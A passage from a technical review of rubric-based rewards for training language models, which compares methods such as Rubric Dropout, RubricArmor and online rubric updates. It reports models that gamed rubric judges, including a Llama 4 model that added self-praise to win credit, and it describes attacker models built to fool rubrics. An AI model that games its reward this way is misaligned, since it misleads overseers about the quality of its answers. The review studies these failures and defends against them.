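Training with the shared criteria shortened answers to an average of 364 tokens, compared with 683 for the original model, 601 after training on five fixed qualities and 425 after training on physicians' rubrics. One likely reason is that the shared list includes a criterion against long or redundant answers. The task may matter too, since brevity is more useful in a summary of a patient's record than in open-ended advice. Yang and colleagues warn that short answers can still contain stock phrases or needless disclaimers.

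GPT-4.1 graded the test answers with rubrics that physicians had written for other conversations. But the 29 shared criteria came from the same part of HealthBench, so this test favors them somewhat. CSEDB is a more independent test because its cases and criteria come from another source. Health-SCORE also puts the selected criteria in the model's instructions during training, so we can't infer from its success what a model would learn from shared criteria it couldn't see.

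### Auditing a reusable rubric

A reusable rubric is also much easier to test for loopholes. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) had one AI model write 500 answers for each criterion, each designed to score well while violating the criterion's intent. A second model graded these answers from 0 to 10. A third, which didn't see the grades, decided whether each high-scoring answer really was an exploit. The fool rate is the share of answers that scored at least 7 and that the third model confirmed as exploits.

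Testing a rubric of 20 criteria this way takes 10,000 attempts, while testing all of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria would take about 24 million. A developer can also fix a shared criterion once for every prompt, although a flaw that nobody notices affects every prompt too.

In the study, the fool rate ranged from 30% to 52% across six sources of reusable rubrics. Roy and colleagues' own rubrics started at 46.4%. They lowered the rate to 36.0% by rewriting the criteria to exclude the exploits they had found, for example by stating what a judge should not reward. Agreement between judges barely changed (Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.531 to 0.519).

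They suggest that their rubrics were easier to exploit than two less specific ones because concrete wording gives an attacker a precise target. The rest of the data doesn't clearly support this. A set of two to four broad principles had the highest fool rate, and criteria so narrow that each applied to about 3% of prompts had the lowest. But narrow criteria may be hard to score well on when they don't fit the prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that they are safer.

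The fool rates are also rough, because human annotators agreed with only 72.7% of the exploits the third model reported. The attacker could read the rubric, which a model in training usually can't, and none of the rubrics was item-specific. The study shows how to find loopholes in a shared rubric, but not whether a model would find the same ones during training.

### The missing experiment

An experiment to settle the question would train copies of one model on the same prompts with the same judge, several times for each of these rewards:

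- a physician's rubric for each prompt
- a generic rubric with about as many criteria
- shared criteria that a model selects for each prompt
- an overall score without a rubric
- an overall score from a judge that has read the physician's rubric

Comparing the physician's rubric with the last reward would separate the effect of the rubric's information from the effect of scoring item by item. All the rubrics should also have the same share of points for penalties. Otherwise, a generic rubric might do better only because it rewards concise answers.

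*Rubric Dropout* offers two suitable measures of exploitation. Every 20 training steps, Yang and colleagues graded new answers with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family. They recorded the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge marked as met but the stronger judge rejected. A consistently lenient training judge would keep the score gap constant, so exploitation would appear as a gap that grows during training. Without a rubric, only the score gap can be measured.

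Neither measure can detect exploitation of what the rubric leaves out, so doctors would also need to compare answers from before and after training without seeing any rubric, and count false statements. The comparison between rewards should use models that have moved equally far from their starting point. Otherwise, a reward that trains the model faster could look more exploitable only because it had changed the model more.

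If training mainly exploits features that rubrics share, runs with item-specific rubrics should produce less false credit for facts than runs with a generic rubric and the same penalties, but their answers should gain as much length and as many disclaimers. If the gap between judges instead grew faster with item-specific rubrics, despite equal penalties, that would be good evidence that item-specific rubrics are easier to exploit.

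## What makes item-specific rubrics harder to exploit?

Models score better on other tests when developers randomly drop criteria, repair the rubric before training, or update it during training. Most gains are a few points, and other AI judges measured nearly all of them. None of these methods stops exploitation completely.

Random dropping, repair and updates also address different weaknesses. Random dropping, like using a stronger judge, mainly limits how much a model gains from judging errors. Repair adds qualities missing from the original rubric. Updates help when a rubric has gone stale, either because the model has developed habits that the rubric doesn't cover or because all the model's answers meet the same criteria.

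### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Many training rubrics repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized". A model can meet that one on every prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. Yang and colleagues, in *Rubric Dropout*, make such habits pay off less reliably:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the judge marks every criterion.
2. The training code ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, but keeps at least three.
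3. It scores all 16 answers on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them is fair.
4. It draws a new selection at the next training step.

One study trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. During training, it also tested the models on questions whose rubrics were unrelated to the training rubrics: 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations and 368 questions from ResearchQA, a science benchmark. Both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the answers.

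Without dropout, the scores Claude gave on these outside tests rose and then fell. On HealthBench, Claude's score for the largest model reached 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The table shows Claude's average scores for steps 400–600.

| Model size (parameters) | Test | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
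|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | HealthBench | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion | ResearchQA | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion | HealthBench | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion | ResearchQA | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion | HealthBench | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 billion | ResearchQA | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout slowed the decay but didn't prevent it. With half the criteria dropped, the largest model still lost 16.4 points on ResearchQA after its peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better model (67.5%) than dropout did late in training (57.4%). But finding the peak requires a stronger judge or a signal such as the self-internalization gap, so dropout is most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop.

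The medical gains are uncertain because nearly every setting had only one run. Only the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped had two. One scored 26.2%, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1%, no better than training without dropout. The science gains are more convincing because they appeared at every model size and reached 7 points.

Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). A variant called Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria and drops each group together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons. The 2.8-point gain comes from the medical model with two runs of each method, and is measured against the weaker ordinary dropout run. Averaging the two runs of each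 method reduces the gain to less than one point.

It isn't clear why dropout works. On average, it shrinks every answer's lead over the others by the same proportion, which the training algorithm's rescaling cancels out, so the remaining effect is noise. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and the code randomly drops five. An answer that leads on only one criterion loses its lead half the time, while one that leads on six and ties on the rest always keeps some of it. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition rather than an established mechanism. It doesn't fully explain dropout's effect on general habits, such as adding a tidy summary, because the habit would still earn credit on about half the prompts at every step.

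Dropout requires no extra judge requests, and the developer can still record the score on the full rubric. However, dropping 60% of the criteria left the medical score half a point lower than ordinary training did. Dropout also can't supply a missing criterion, so it won't help if the rubric for the 50 kg user has no criterion about alcohol.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing and vague criteria before training starts. In one of their examples, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, searches for such answers:

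1. A model writes a first rubric from the question.
2. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes its flaw.
3. One judge checks that the answer gets full marks. Another, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer model approves the new criteria.
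5. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three in a row bring no accepted revision.

The first test used nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was already known. With first-draft rubrics, GPT-4.1 mini picked the better answer 70.1% of the time. This rose to 74.0% with the method from *Chasing the Tail*, which refines rubrics by comparing strong answers, and to 77.1% with RubricArmor. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing out the bad answers. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark), so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

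The benefit depended on which model wrote the rubrics. Accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model used for the main results, but by less than a percentage point with GLM-5.1, which started at 85.4%.

They then trained three small models on 2,000 chat prompts. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 28.9 on the difficult HealthBench conversations before training, 29.6 after training with the first-draft rubrics and 32.2 after training with the repaired ones. Physicians wrote the test criteria, so the repaired rubrics can't simply have matched the test. But GPT-4.1 graded the test and GPT-4.1 mini supplied the training reward, and a model trained against one judge can learn to score well with other judges from the same family.

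Training also lasted only about 47 steps (three passes through the data at 128 prompts per step), whereas the medical scores in *Rubric Dropout* didn't start to fall until about step 240. The experiment therefore shows that repaired rubrics are better rewards early in training, but not that they keep working over longer runs.

RubricArmor can find only flaws that its models can detect. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) relies less on models' judgment because it uses questions that the available evidence can't answer and checks false claims with a program instead of an AI judge. In one case, an answer that gave a definite probability of 0.0% scored 64 points more than an honest answer. RubricArmor wouldn't repair the rubric if its quality judge accepted such a figure. A successful round takes at least six model requests, but the developer makes them only once per rubric.

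### Updating the rubric during training

Neither a rubric's author nor an attacker can foresee every habit that a model will develop. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore add criteria during training. At each step, the model being trained and a comparison model answer the same prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of these answers, looking for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and for signs of reward hacking. It writes weighted criteria based on what it finds, and a further request merges duplicates. The method then adds about eight new criteria to the human-written ones before scoring.

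The comparison model was either the original model or the version from the previous training step. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The GPQA-Diamond figures come from separate runs on expert science and math questions.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
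| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Same, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Same, plus criteria from pairs (original model) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| Same, plus criteria from pairs (previous step) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Training on human-written rubrics alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but that whole gain disappears after correcting for response length. Adding criteria from pairs of responses raised the win rate by another 8 or 9 points before the correction and 2 to 4 after it. With the correction, the fixed general criteria did about as well as one of the two pairwise versions. AI judges decided all the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard comparisons. GPQA-Diamond needs no AI judge, but the best gain there over the human-written rubric was about four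 of its 198 questions.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error an incomplete rubric introduces into a training step is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. This result supports adding criteria that belong in the rubric, but the proof assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct. The method adds about nine requests per prompt to the 16 needed for grading.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, use a similar idea to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports:

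1. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes criteria for each question from web search results. These stay in the rubric throughout.
2. At each step, it reads the model's answers and search results, then proposes one to five new criteria, including penalties for bad habits.
3. After scoring, the training code removes any added criterion on which all the answers got the same score. It keeps a limited number of the rest, favoring those on which scores varied most.

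In a small demonstration, a model was trained on a single request for a survey paper, using a rubric that began with one criterion. Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code. The updated rubric penalized the code, which became less common than in a run with a fixed rubric.

In the main experiment, removing the updates lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued. Much of the method's value may come from the initial search. After 500 steps without updates, models trained with search-based rubrics averaged 56.7, compared with 55.6 for rubrics written without a search and 54.8 for one general rubric. The starting model averaged 54.7 on these benchmarks, which AI judges also graded.

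Removing criteria that don't distinguish between answers saves computation, but it can discard a criterion that becomes useful later. If no current answer includes code, the filter removes the penalty for including it, and GPT-4.1 has to propose that penalty again if later answers include code.

### Scores that no longer compare

Suppose an answer to the 50 kg user gives the right dose and advises asking a pharmacist. It scores 100% under a rubric with only those two criteria. If an update adds two criteria that the answer misses, its score falls to 50%. Training can continue normally, because the algorithm compares answers scored with the same rubric at the same step. But the developer can no longer tell from the reward whether the model is improving or when to stop. Updates can also change the standard unintentionally, as happened when unchecked revisions made a rubric reject almost every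 correct report.

Shao and colleagues found that training reward and scores on outside benchmarks usually rose together within a run, but the runs with the highest reward didn't always score best on those benchmarks. They suspect this mismatch comes from differences in judges, tasks and rubrics, so changing criteria may not be the main cause.

*AMARIS* (2026) keeps a fixed set of criteria alongside an adaptive one, which gives the developer something constant to track. However, the model still trains on the fixed criteria and can learn to exploit them. Rezaei and colleagues instead tested their models on separate questions ten times per pass through the data, using human-written rubrics that never changed.

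### Criteria against known tricks

A simpler remedy is to add a criterion for each trick that developers have already seen. In early training runs for *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Llama 4 model began adding claims such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", and the judge gave it credit. Rezaei and colleagues report that *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues) had found similar self-praise earlier that year.

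He et al. added two criteria to every rubric. One requires an answer free of oddities such as long self-evaluation, and the other requires a complete last sentence. They also trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its F1 agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728.

The reward was all-or-nothing, so an answer that failed either new criterion received no reward. The new criteria would be weaker if the reward were the share of criteria met, because a boast that led the judge to wrongly mark two criteria as met would still raise the reward, even after failing the criterion against boasting.

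The paper reports that the added criteria fully solved the problem, but supports this only with examples. The complete method raised the model's score on the AdvancedIF benchmark from 51.4 to 58.1, as graded by o3-mini. On IFEval, where programs do the grading, the score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0, though the model had little room to improve.

A list of tricks covers only those its writers have noticed, and the judge still has to recognize each one. Some habits, such as advising the reader to see a doctor, are also hard to ban because they are padding in some answers but essential in others. In *CARE* (2026), a model extends the list during training by comparing an answer with a reference answer. It adds criteria against any reward hacking it finds. If it finds none, it looks for other differences in quality.

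### Secret and separate rubrics

Teachers keep task-specific rubrics from students to avoid giving away the answers, and models in training usually don't see theirs either. But a model can infer part of a rubric from its scores. In Rezaei and colleagues' runs, the model saw each prompt three times and gave 16 answers each time, so it got 48 scores from that prompt's rubric, which could teach it a lot about what the rubric rewards.

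Secrecy is more useful for evaluation. HealthBench's rubrics are public, so a developer can train on them, as *Rubrics as Rewards* did. A research agent could also find published rubrics through web search. Keeping rubrics secret prevents both, but then outsiders can't find mistakes in them, such as the physicians' contradictory criteria about pressure during labor. Expert-written rubrics that could have improved training also go unused.

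An evaluation needs a different judge from the one used in training, as well as a different rubric. The outside tests in *Rubric Dropout* shared no criteria with training, yet the scores GPT-4o mini gave on HealthBench kept rising after Claude's had begun to fall. A developer who changed the rubric but kept GPT-4o mini as the judge would have missed the decline.

### Which remedy fits which weakness?

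| Remedy | Judge error | Omitted qualities | Staleness | How researchers measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Limits the benefit | No | Partly, by varying the criteria | A different AI judge |
| RubricArmor | Partly, through clearer criteria | Yes, before training | No | Known better answers for the rubrics, an AI judge for the trained models |
| Criteria from pairs of answers | Partly | Yes | Yes | AI judges, plus small gains on GPQA-Diamond |
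| DR Tulu's evolving rubrics | Partly | Yes | Yes | AI judges |
| Criteria against known tricks | Only for listed tricks | Only for listed tricks | No | Examples |
| Judge trained on human verdicts | Yes | No | No | Human verdicts |

None of these studies asked people to compare answers from models trained with and without the remedy. This gap matters most for qualities the rubrics omit, because an AI judge may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the new criteria.

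A developer could combine the methods, for example by repairing the rubrics before training and then using dropout, but none of these papers tested that. Dropout would sometimes remove a criterion added to block a trick. Yang and colleagues suggest a variant that never removes certain criteria, which would solve this, but they haven't tested it.
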